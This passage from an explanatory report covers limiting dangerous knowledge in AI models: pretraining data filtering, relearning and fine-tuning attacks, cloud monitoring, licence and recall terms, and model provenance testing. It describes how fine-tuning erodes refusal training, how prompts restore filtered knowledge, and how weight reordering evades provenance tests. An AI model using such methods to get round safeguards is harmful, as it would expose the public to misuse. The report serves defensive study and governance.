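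The other safeguards try to control knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could prevent the model from learning it. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using the full dataset for some and filtered versions for others.

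The filter had up to two steps. In the first, software searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. In the second, a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts selected which of these documents to remove. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document found in the first step, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier in the final training stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

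To avoid working with real weapons instructions, the researchers measured *proxy knowledge*, meaning facts that experts associate with biological threats but that are fairly harmless in themselves. The public multiple-choice test they used had a serious flaw, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. On a second set of 1,076 questions, they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the choices.

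On the second set, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, although benchmarks can miss effects of removing so much text.

The researchers then trained the models further on biological text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models with safeguards added after training. Even ordinary training on encyclopedia articles quickly weakened some of the added safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Fine-tuner C could therefore weaken a safeguard by accident while training A's model for a harmless purpose.

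Filtering is cheap if a developer does it before training. The classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model, but the whole filtering run reserved 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. If the time grew in proportion to the data, filtering A's 15 trillion tokens would take about 78,500 chip-hours and cost $157,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is less than 2% of the $8.8 million estimate for retraining. If A filters the data only after the tester complains, it has to pay for both filtering and retraining.

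*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had one of Anthropic's Claude models write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with the abstract that contained the answer. A chatbot with web search or a retrieval store may therefore regain much of the knowledge that its developer kept out of the weights.

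The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. This argument is fair when a document states the answer plainly, but less so when the reader needs help understanding it. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the supplied passages. It worked well alongside filtering, though no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

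### What later studies found

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether a developer could remove harmful material without losing as much useful text. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They excluded individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a page that mentioned a disease.

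Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to the model's ability in biology. It also worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it.

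Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to relearn the material, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the protection is still weak, because one H100 chip could train the model on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute, by the formula used earlier for training compute.

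The least encouraging result concerns specialised biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, either including or excluding those from viruses. Excluding the viral sequences made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, which cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

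Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long training attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in chip time. The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because *Deep Ignorance* never claimed that computing power was the main obstacle. It says suitable data is probably harder to obtain, and notes that the public test and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may lack the data or the skill. Filtering therefore offers more protection against a novice than against a well-equipped laboratory.

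*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for very narrow topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. Filtering is likely to be difficult for cyberattacks because a model that can find and repair software flaws already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a possible way to keep such knowledge available to legitimate users. The method concentrates selected knowledge in separate parts of a model during training. The researchers did this for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in a model with 800 million weights. A developer could serve the complete model to approved scientists and leave those parts out for everyone else. The developer could also leave them out when publishing the model's weights.

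### Who monitors a closed model on a cloud service

The developer of a closed model can block requests and suspend customers, so it does not have to rely on changing the weights alone. When a cloud company resells the model, the two companies have to divide that work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets rules that apply to the company's most capable models on every cloud. Customers' prompts and the model's answers normally stay in storage for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them. Anthropic says checking each request separately isn't enough because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

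The clouds apply these rules differently.

| Service | Who runs Claude | Who screens the traffic | Who may see the logs | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, with Anthropic's real-time classifiers also applying | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google | Google and Anthropic | Google; the companies' accounts differ on Anthropic | Google |
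| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. Eligible customers can avoid this storage until the end of 2026. AWS does not pass the logs to Anthropic, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or does not answer its questions.

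In June 2026, customers using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic for possible human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now treats that setting as a legacy option and no longer shares the content. Some model developers still require human review as a condition of access, but AWS can carry out that review itself.

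Google's rules are less clear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that both Google and the developer use automated tools to examine logs from the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models. Google staff can assess flagged prompts and suspend the customer. Under the same document, customers must share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but under Anthropic's retention policy, the data stay in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there without copying them, but a customer with confidential data should get a written answer about this. Google Cloud also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages.

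On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and processes the data. For the models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft checks prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Two Foundry customers may therefore have to appeal a mistaken suspension to different companies.

Keeping logs with the cloud company protects customers' privacy from the developer, but it means no company sees all the traffic to a model. If AWS discovers a new kind of misuse, it has to tell Anthropic enough for Anthropic to improve the safeguards elsewhere.

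Open-weight models get less monitoring even on these services. AWS keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but not for its open-weight ones. Google's stricter rules don't cover them either. This is partly reasonable, because people can run open-weight models without a cloud company watching, but someone who wants to misuse one and lacks the hardware or skill to run it may still depend on a host.

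### What stays with open weights

Once someone downloads A's model, A can no longer check their requests or suspend them. A can only build some protection into the weights before release, through unlearning, refusal training or its choice of training data.

Some developers of biology models have done this. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins.

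In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* found that several large language model developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had tested the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model's training, lists personal data and sexual content among the things its developer filtered. It promises detection tailored to individual harms in future, but its description of the filter does not mention weapons. A company that builds on a model needs more detail than a statement that the developer "filtered harmful data".

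### The dispute over releasing weights

People who favour holding back a dangerous model argue that the developer cannot reverse a release. The developer can give a closed model a better classifier the day after a tester finds a problem, but it cannot fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The public also bears much of the risk without having agreed to it.

Supporters of openness point out that independent researchers need access to a model's weights to find faults and develop safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* depended on such access and published its models so that others could test them, but withheld the text it had filtered out. Open weights also let hospitals and universities use AI without sending private data to a large company, and keep a few developers from controlling who may use the technology.

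*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the tools for removing dangerous knowledge can also remove historical facts or political views. If other developers unknowingly train on the altered data, their models will have the same omissions. The danger is greatest when a developer keeps its filtering rules secret. Publishing the filtered categories and error rates would let outsiders check for political censorship, even if the developer had to withhold the most sensitive examples.

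The argument for withholding a model is strongest when it offers serious help that people cannot get elsewhere. The argument weakens once other open models offer the same help, because withholding one model then protects few people. *Deep Ignorance* estimated in 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months, so withholding a model may only delay access to that help. But a delay of even a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software.

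A developer can sometimes release a filtered model publicly and offer the full version to vetted researchers through an API. Legitimate users lose some freedom under this arrangement, but it is easier to justify than withholding a model whose remaining abilities are mostly harmless.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Filtering and unlearning require someone to know what to remove. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but nobody could have known to remove knowledge of them.

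The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government coordinated their response after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

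A developer could not have prevented this by deleting instructions for the attacks, because the discoveries were new. It would have had to remove much of the model's mathematical ability, which defenders also need. The companies are instead adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They can do this because they still control those models.

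An open-weight model can become more dangerous after release even if nobody changes its weights. If secret attack methods became public, a user could put them in the prompt, as *Deep Ignorance* did with scientific abstracts. A model too weak to discover an attack might still be able to explain or apply it. Its developer could not add a filter to the copies people had already downloaded, and independent hosts could not design a precise one while the methods were still secret.

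Replacing the vulnerable cryptography is the more effective remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The switch protects their systems whether an attacker uses Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

Some such discoveries are better published than kept secret. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with a model, on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication helped other cryptographers without exposing the public. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, which makes delaying publication easier to defend. But outsiders have to trust the companies and the government to judge how long the delay should last.

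### The tester's complaint in the fictional chain

The tester sends E a short description of the problem and offers the full record through a secure channel. E should let as few people as possible see the record because it contains the harmful material. E also needs a specialist to judge the record, since a chatbot can give confident advice about a weapon that would never work.

The specialist confirms the danger and repeats the earlier comparison with search and the retrieval store switched off. C's model gives dangerous help in 30 of 60 answers. A's original model does so in 2 and refuses in the other 58. C's training data contain nothing about weapons, so C's fine-tuning has probably weakened A's refusal training and exposed knowledge that was already in A's weights.

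E and inference host D can add classifiers that day, and C can repeat the refusal training at little cost. These steps protect people who might misuse D's service by accident or on impulse, but a determined user can still download A's or C's model. Repository host B can withdraw both models, though that would not affect existing copies.

If several open models already give the same help, A would achieve little by withdrawing its own, but it should still filter the training data for its next model. If A's model is the first to offer such help, A should withdraw it at once, because every download adds a copy that nobody can recall. A could then try unlearning and have specialists test the result before publishing a replacement.

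The woman could hold A to a deadline and complain to an authority if A missed it. The tester has no equivalent right, and A does not have to reply to the tester. If A ignores the report, the tester can alert the UK AI Security Institute or the European Commission, or publish a warning that leaves out the prompts and answers.

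## What licences and service contracts add

No law requires developer A to answer the safety tester, but A could promise in its customer contracts to investigate every report of dangerous output within a week. A customer could then hold A to that promise. A supplier's contract can also require customers to install new versions and pass on complaints, and let the supplier suspend any customer that refuses.

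A contract cannot impose duties on people who never agreed to it, or cancel duties that a company owes them. Suppose application builder E's contract with inference host D makes D responsible for all complaints. E still has to answer a complaint from the woman its chatbot accuses, because she is not a party to that contract. At most, the clause may help E recover its costs from D.

Open-weight developers publish their models to strangers, so they try to bind every user to the licence. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), a person accepts the terms by using or distributing any part of the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply no matter where someone got the model. A court might decide that a person who received an unlabelled copy from a friend never accepted the terms. The developer could then sue for copyright infringement, but only if copyright protects the weights.

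### Four licences compared

Meta's and Google's terms are custom licences. OpenRAIL licences are standard texts that let anyone use and change a model but forbid certain uses. A well-known one is CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), written for image models such as Stable Diffusion. Apache 2.0 is a software licence that many developers also use for models. It is *permissive*, meaning it lets people do almost anything if they keep certain notices.

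| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duty to adopt updates | Right to restrict or end use | What derived models must carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Illegal uses and those listed in Meta's use policy | None | Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete Llama | A copy of the licence and a name that starts with "Llama" |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Illegal uses and a list that includes defamation and exploiting minors | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version | The developer can restrict uses that break the licence, "remotely or otherwise" | At least the same use restrictions, in an enforceable form |
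| Older Gemma models | Illegal uses and those listed in Google's use policy | None | Google can restrict or end use after a breach, and the user must then delete Gemma and derived models | The same use restrictions, in an enforceable form |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None | None, except that people who bring certain patent lawsuits lose their patent rights | A copy of the licence, existing notices and a note of changed files |

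The bans on certain uses restrict what people do with a model, whatever its weights contain. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M forbids people to spread verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others". E had no such purpose when its chatbot accused the woman. The separate ban on defaming people does not mention purpose, so a developer using this licence might be able to claim that E breached it. The list of banned uses does not mention weapons, but it includes any illegal use.

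The developer promises very little in return. It supplies the model "as is" under all four licences, so fine-tuner C has no claim under any of them if A's weights contain a stolen novel or generate false criminal records.

A licence can also exclude people based on location. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives companies based mainly in the EU no rights in the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), though people there may use products built on these models. If the licence for A's model had such a term, a German company in C's position would not be allowed to fine-tune it.

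### The clause that required updates

Only CreativeML OpenRAIL-M asks users to keep their copy of the model current, and the next licence in the family, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped that duty. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, explains that BigScience, the research project behind the early open language model BLOOM, originally wanted the clause for serious failures. If a model turned out to be dangerous, users would have to make reasonable efforts to move to a repaired version. Some developers objected that the wording could make them pay to install every new version, even a worse one.

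The objection was fair, but a narrower clause would have met it. A licence could require users to adopt a new version only when the developer labels it a safety or legal correction, and give them a reasonable time to do so. Without such a clause, an open-weight developer has to rely on users to update voluntarily, as the Swiss AI Initiative does with Apertus. Most of these licences therefore fall short of CNIL's advice to require the use of updated versions by contract.

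### Ending a licence after a breach

Meta and Google can end a user's licence only if the user breaks it. A company that downloaded Llama and complied with the licence can keep running an old version after Meta has found a fault in it. People who had downloaded Gemma before it generated false allegations against Senator Blackburn could also keep running it.

The wording also affects what a user has to delete after a breach. Google's terms expressly cover derived models, including models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Meta requires the user to delete the "Llama Materials", defined as Meta's own model and documentation or any part of them, and says users own the changes they make. A fine-tuned copy of Llama still contains most of what Meta made, so Meta could argue that the user must delete it too. Meta would find it harder to argue this about a new model trained only on Llama's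 outputs.

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence doesn't require deletion. It gives the developer the right to restrict a model remotely, but this is of little use once someone has downloaded the weights, because the developer has no connection to that copy. The right could help if the user reaches the model through the developer's own service.

Meta's naming rule is mainly about its brand, but it could also help people trace a fault. Someone who finds a harmful answer from a model called "Llama-Clinic" at least knows whose base model to test.

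### Why a permissive licence leaves no power to recall

Google released its latest open models under Apache 2.0, whose terms for modifying and reusing a model are widely understood, according to its *Gemma 4* (2026). Earlier Gemma models remain under the older terms, which include a list of forbidden uses, a duty to pass that list on and a right for Google to demand deletion. Google dropped all three for Gemma 4.

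Apache's copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Google can stop offering Gemma 4 for download, but people who already have it can keep it and lawfully give copies to new users on the same terms. Google could publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but it would have no contractual right to require them to.

Like Apache, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, but subject to its other terms. A developer that chooses it over Apache gets more control over misuse, but still cannot recall a model from people who follow the licence.

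A permissive licence does not override anyone else's rights. If A releases a model under Apache 2.0, C has A's permission to copy the weights, but not that of the songwriter whose lyrics are in them. A German court can still order C to stop copying the lyrics.

Meta now uses both kinds of licence. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, as Verdict reported. In October it released a much larger model under its own Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta named four services that would offer the larger model for download and seven that would run it for users. Even with a strong recall clause, Meta would have to get all eleven services and everyone who had downloaded the weights to act.

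China also has a standard licence written for models. It is bilingual and managed by the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The phone maker vivo used it for its BlueLM language model. AboutCode's *OpenAtom Model License, Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of licence texts, classifies the licence as permissive. If that classification is right, vivo probably has little more contractual power to recall BlueLM than Google has to recall Gemma 4.

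Downstream companies can add their own conditions to a permissively licensed model. Apache 2.0 covers the Muse Glimmer base model, but NVIDIA (2026) applies its own model agreement to the version it offers and its trial terms to the service. Meta cannot recall the weights, but NVIDIA can cut off a user of its service. That user can still download the base model from Hugging Face.

### What service contracts can do

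A company that runs a model for its customers can replace or suspend it without changing anything on the customers' machines. Service contracts therefore give more practical control than licences, provided they make clear who does what. The table shows the usual starting point for three kinds of service. A contract can refine that starting point but not override it.

| Question | Developer's API | Cloud company that runs the model | Repository host |
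|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the processor for customers' data? | The developer, if it only follows the customer's instructions | The cloud company, on the same condition | The host, for files it merely stores for the uploader |
| Who answers people's data requests? | The application builder, with the developer's help | The application builder, with the cloud company's help | The uploader, or the host for processing it controls |
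| Who can suspend use? | The developer | The cloud company, or the developer if it runs the model | The host can block the page and files, but not downloaded copies |

In the second column, AWS has to help E answer the woman if AWS acts as E's processor. But AWS does not train the models it resells and may be unable to correct them. E's contract with AWS should therefore set out how, and how quickly, AWS will pass her complaint to the model's developer.

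Cloud customers may also have to follow the developer's licence with little help. Databricks, which offers other companies' models on its data platform, lists the licences and use policies for these models and makes customers responsible for complying with them. A customer that switches from Claude to Llama on the platform has to read different rules. Making customers responsible is reasonable for forbidden uses, because they know what their products do, but less so for updates, because Databricks decides which versions it offers.

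Meta's use policy for Llama 4 directs people to report problems with the model on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Public reports work for ordinary software faults, but someone reporting a false accusation made by the model would have to repeat it in public, and a tester reporting weapons advice would have to publish the advice or leave out the evidence.

### Who pays when an outsider sues

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's losses, often including the cost of a lawsuit. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who uses or distributes the model must indemnify Meta against outsiders' claims related to that use.

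Read literally, the clause could make C pay for a fault C did not cause. Suppose A used the same wording, and a songwriter sued A because C's product recited lyrics that A's training had put in the weights. A could ask C to cover the claim. C might persuade a court to read the clause more narrowly, but negotiating an exception for anything already in the base model would be safer.

Another clause ends a rights holder's own licence to use Llama if it sues Meta claiming that Llama's outputs infringe its copyright. A publisher that has built a search tool on the model would have to replace the tool before suing.

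Google's terms for older Gemma models do not require users to indemnify Google, but they make users responsible for outputs and exclude Google's liability as far as the law allows. Under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a company that redistributes the model may sell a warranty or indemnity, but it must then protect the model's original contributors against claims arising from that promise.

A paying customer can in turn ask the supplier for an indemnity. E should check whether it covers privacy and defamation as well as copyright, and whether it lapses if E changes the model or switches off a filter. Even a generous indemnity only compensates E financially. It does not remove the accusation or the lyrics from the model, and it does not help if the supplier is bankrupt.

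### Restrictions that disappear on the way to an application

Use restrictions work only if each company passes them on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked how often this happens. They collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They used software to analyse the code's structure and find projects that ran a model rather than only mentioning it in a comment. That left 136,375 projects, which used 6,999 of the models.

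A second program compared the licences. It recorded a conflict when, for example, a model's licence required people to pass on its use restrictions and the application had only a permissive licence. It could assess 362,424 links between a model and an application, and 35.5% of them had a conflict. Most of the conflicts involved licences written for AI models. Only 0.4% of the applications that used a model with such a licence kept a licence of the same type.

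The figure depends heavily on how one reads those AI licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were designed for ordinary software, the share of conflicts fell to 3.2%. About 86% of the conflicts found by the first method start with an AI-specific licence. Without them, that method would find conflicts in only about 5% of all links, which is close to the second result.

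An application's licence normally covers its own code. Code that only names a model usually downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still appears. For those projects, a permissive licence on the code does not remove the model's restrictions. The study is therefore better evidence that applications fail to tell users about the restrictions than that 35.5% of them have unlawfully relicensed a model. The result also depends on correct labels, as Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a stricter lawyer might find more conflicts.

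The missing notices still matter for removal. If an application leaves out a licence that contains the developer's contact address and a duty to update, the application's users will see neither.

Derived models are a more direct test because they contain the original weights or depend on them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how licences change from one model to the next on Hugging Face. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences, such as Gemma's, Llama's and the OpenRAIL family, to more permissive ones. A fine-tuner that replaces Gemma's terms with a permissive licence breaks its duty to pass on the restrictions. The researchers conclude that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of legal action does.

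### What is known of enforcement

That lack of fear may be rational. A developer can sue, but the RAIL Initiative advises it to contact the user first, since the breach may be a mistake. If that fails, the developer can ask the model's host to take it down. Outsiders can also tell the developer or the host about a derived model released without the original restrictions. The tester could therefore report C's model if C had dropped A's restrictions. However, the host would not have to act on a breach of contract in the same way that it must act on illegal content.

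In 2023, Hugging Face relied on a component's licence to remove a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. The case shows that a host can enforce a licence much faster than a court can.

The RAIL Initiative argues in its guide to the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that use restrictions deter people even when nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible. It accepts that this may not be enough for an openly released model. Deterrence probably works best on companies like E, which can be identified, have assets and have customers who may ask about licences. Someone who publishes an undressing adapter anonymously has much less to lose.

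### A removal agreement for companies A, C, D and E

The licence is poorly suited to detailed promises about removal, because the developer writes it for everyone and rarely knows who has accepted it. Companies that know one another can sign a separate agreement, even if the model has a permissive licence. For example, C can promise A that it will delete old weights that Apache 2.0 would otherwise let it keep.

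A does not know E, so the four companies are unlikely to sign one document. Instead, A can put the clauses in a standard agreement with C, C can repeat them in its contract with D, and D can repeat them in its contract with E. Each company can then enforce the clauses against a company it has a contract with.

| Clause | What it should require |
|---|---|
| Contact point | Each company names a person who can act on complaints and provides a secure channel. It forwards a complaint within two working days. |
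| Time limits | E and D add a filter within one working day if a test confirms the fault. A and C state within 14 days what they will repair. |
| Updated model | A delivers new weights and explains what it changed. C rebuilds its derived model within 30 days, and D starts running it within another seven. |
| Deletion of old versions | C and D delete old weights and backups within 14 days of D's switch, except for a locked copy that the law requires them to keep. |
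| Proof | A supplies the test prompts, settings and results from before and after the repair. C and D sign a list of the files they have deleted. |
| Cost sharing | Each company pays for its own urgent steps. The company whose component caused the fault then repays the others' reasonable costs, up to an agreed limit. |

These time limits have to be shorter than the legal ones. E has one month to reply to the woman, and it cannot give her a useful answer if C leaves her complaint untouched for three weeks. In the fictional case, A published its repaired weights on 8 September 2026. Under these clauses, C would have finished its new model by 8 October, D would have been running it by 15 October, and the old copies would have been deleted by 29 October. Without these clauses, E might have to keep its filter running indefinitely.

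The update clause should cover only versions that correct a legal or safety fault, to avoid the objection to the OpenRAIL clause. C also needs alternatives to adopting A's new version if it makes C's product much worse. C could repair its own copy by unlearning, provided the repaired copy passes the same tests, or stop distributing the model.

Cost sharing is easy to apply to the woman's complaint, because the tests traced the accusation to A's base model. A would repay C for rebuilding the derived model, which costs about $600 in computing and probably much more in staff time. The tester's complaint is harder because A's weights contained the weapons knowledge, but C's fine-tuning weakened the training that had stopped the model from sharing it. The agreement needs a rule for cases like this, such as splitting the cost equally unless the tests show that one company contributed more.

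A will not sign an open-ended promise to spend $9 million on full retraining whenever a customer complains, so the agreement should list the cases in which A must consider retraining and let the others leave without a penalty if it refuses. The clauses on deletion and proof must still bind them after the contracts end, because C and D may still have the old weights.

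## Reaching copies and derived models, and checking the result

A removal agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Many others may have downloaded developer A's model before A repaired it, and some will have altered it or built it into a product without telling A. Graßhoff and colleagues use the term *models in the dark* for derived models that people further up the chain cannot properly see or trace. If the original model holds personal data, each derived model can contain another copy of those data, held by someone else.

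The person who complains also rarely knows which models are behind a chatbot. The chain may even loop back, since A might train its next model on text that fine-tuner C's model wrote.

### Three ways of supplying a model

Which customers get A's repair depends on how A supplied the model. If A offers it only as a service, every customer gets the new version once A replaces the weights on its own machines.

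If A gave the weights to *known recipients*, it can send each of them the new version, in line with Article 19 of the GDPR and many contracts. This is expensive, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so supplying 1,000 recipients means sending 140 terabytes. Graßhoff and colleagues know of no established way to shrink such updates.

If A *published* the weights, it has a download count and perhaps some registered accounts, but it does not know who received a copy from someone else. Article 17(2) requires only reasonable steps, and CNIL accepts in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that after an open-source release a company may be unable to name the recipients when a person asks who has their data. A notice on the download page will mostly reach people who return to it, and someone who already has a working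 copy has little reason to do so.

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, though they doubt anyone could enforce its use. Because a file of weights cannot fetch updates by itself, the program that runs it would have to check for new versions, and the user could switch that check off.

Publishing a repaired model also lets attackers compare it with the old version when they try to reconstruct the removed data. The developer of a closed model can at least withdraw the old version.

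### Tracing derived models

The easiest way to find derived models is to read what their makers declare. On Hugging Face, an uploader can add a tag that names the model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used these tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree, starting with IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derived models across five generations. But only 67% of all the models had a model card, the page that normally explains what a model is and where it came from.

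Information also gets lost from one generation of models to the next. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, followed the descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses. The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved about every 1.3 generations. After one generation, public information was enough to determine which restrictions applied for only 38% of models. That figure was higher in some of the next few generations, then fell to 9% by the seventh.

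The study measured licence terms rather than memorised data, but a warning about a fault can be lost in the same way. Copying a model's weights copies everything they hold, whereas someone has to add the warning again to each new model's page. Xu and colleagues also modelled remedies. Automatically copying licence information from parent to child models did little unless a platform enforced it almost everywhere, and it could not help when the parent had no information to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms helped even with moderate enforcement.

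CNIL has built Genmod, a tool for searching these family trees. A user enters a model's name and gets its ancestors and descendants. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes the question behind it: if a dataset contains wrong information about someone, which models might have learned it? CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 and a faster version, also available in English, in August 2026. According to CNIL's *AI* (2026), the new version searches every generation in about twenty seconds, and its data, which come from Hugging Face's public records, now update weekly.

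Genmod gives A a list of models to test. It cannot show whether a descendant still produces the accusation, and it misses models that people keep private, store on other sites or upload without naming the parent.

If someone hides a model's origin, a tester can compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while separately trained models have unrelated weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test of whether two models could have come from separate training runs. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. Someone can defeat the simpler version of the test by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but stops its weights from lining up with the parent's.

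When the tester cannot access the weights, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the models' answers instead. The tester gives the suspect model and its supposed parent many random prompts and counts how often they predict the same next token, then does the same with unrelated models as a control. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than the unrelated models do, the test is inconclusive. An application's hidden instructions and filters could also distort the comparison.

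A simpler way to identify exact copies is the *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single number in a file changes its hash.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parentage, including Genmod | A public page that names the parent | Undeclared or false parentage; models on other sites |
| File hash | The file's hash and a list to compare it with | Any altered file |
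| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | Closed models; some deliberately disguised ones |
| Comparison of answers | A way to query both models | Models that have changed too much |

None of these methods can find a copy on a private machine that outsiders cannot query.

### The models that Civitai banned

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how people copied Civitai's banned models of real people to Hugging Face in 2025. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that uploaded the models in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. People could find each copy through a separate website by entering the model's old name, old address or hash.

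Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had recorded the names and hashes of the models Civitai deleted. 404 Media's reporter entered their data into the website and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so these copies may have been about a tenth of the total. The others may no longer exist, or may be somewhere nobody has looked.

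Hugging Face could have used the same list of hashes to find the copies itself. That would have caught these users, who evidently uploaded the files unchanged, but others could avoid detection by altering each file slightly. Staff would still have to decide what to remove, since not every model of a real person is meant for abuse. Two of the copies imitated Vladimir Putin, for example, and people may have wanted them for satire.

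Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found, and on 24 July 2025 it reported that the company had removed some of them. Others were still available, including one that imitated an actress and referred to a film from when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer soon found more such models in their accounts. The company's spokeswoman had asked people to report specific content. Hosts have to act on such notices, but reporting one address at a time works poorly when a program uploads models in batches.

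### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

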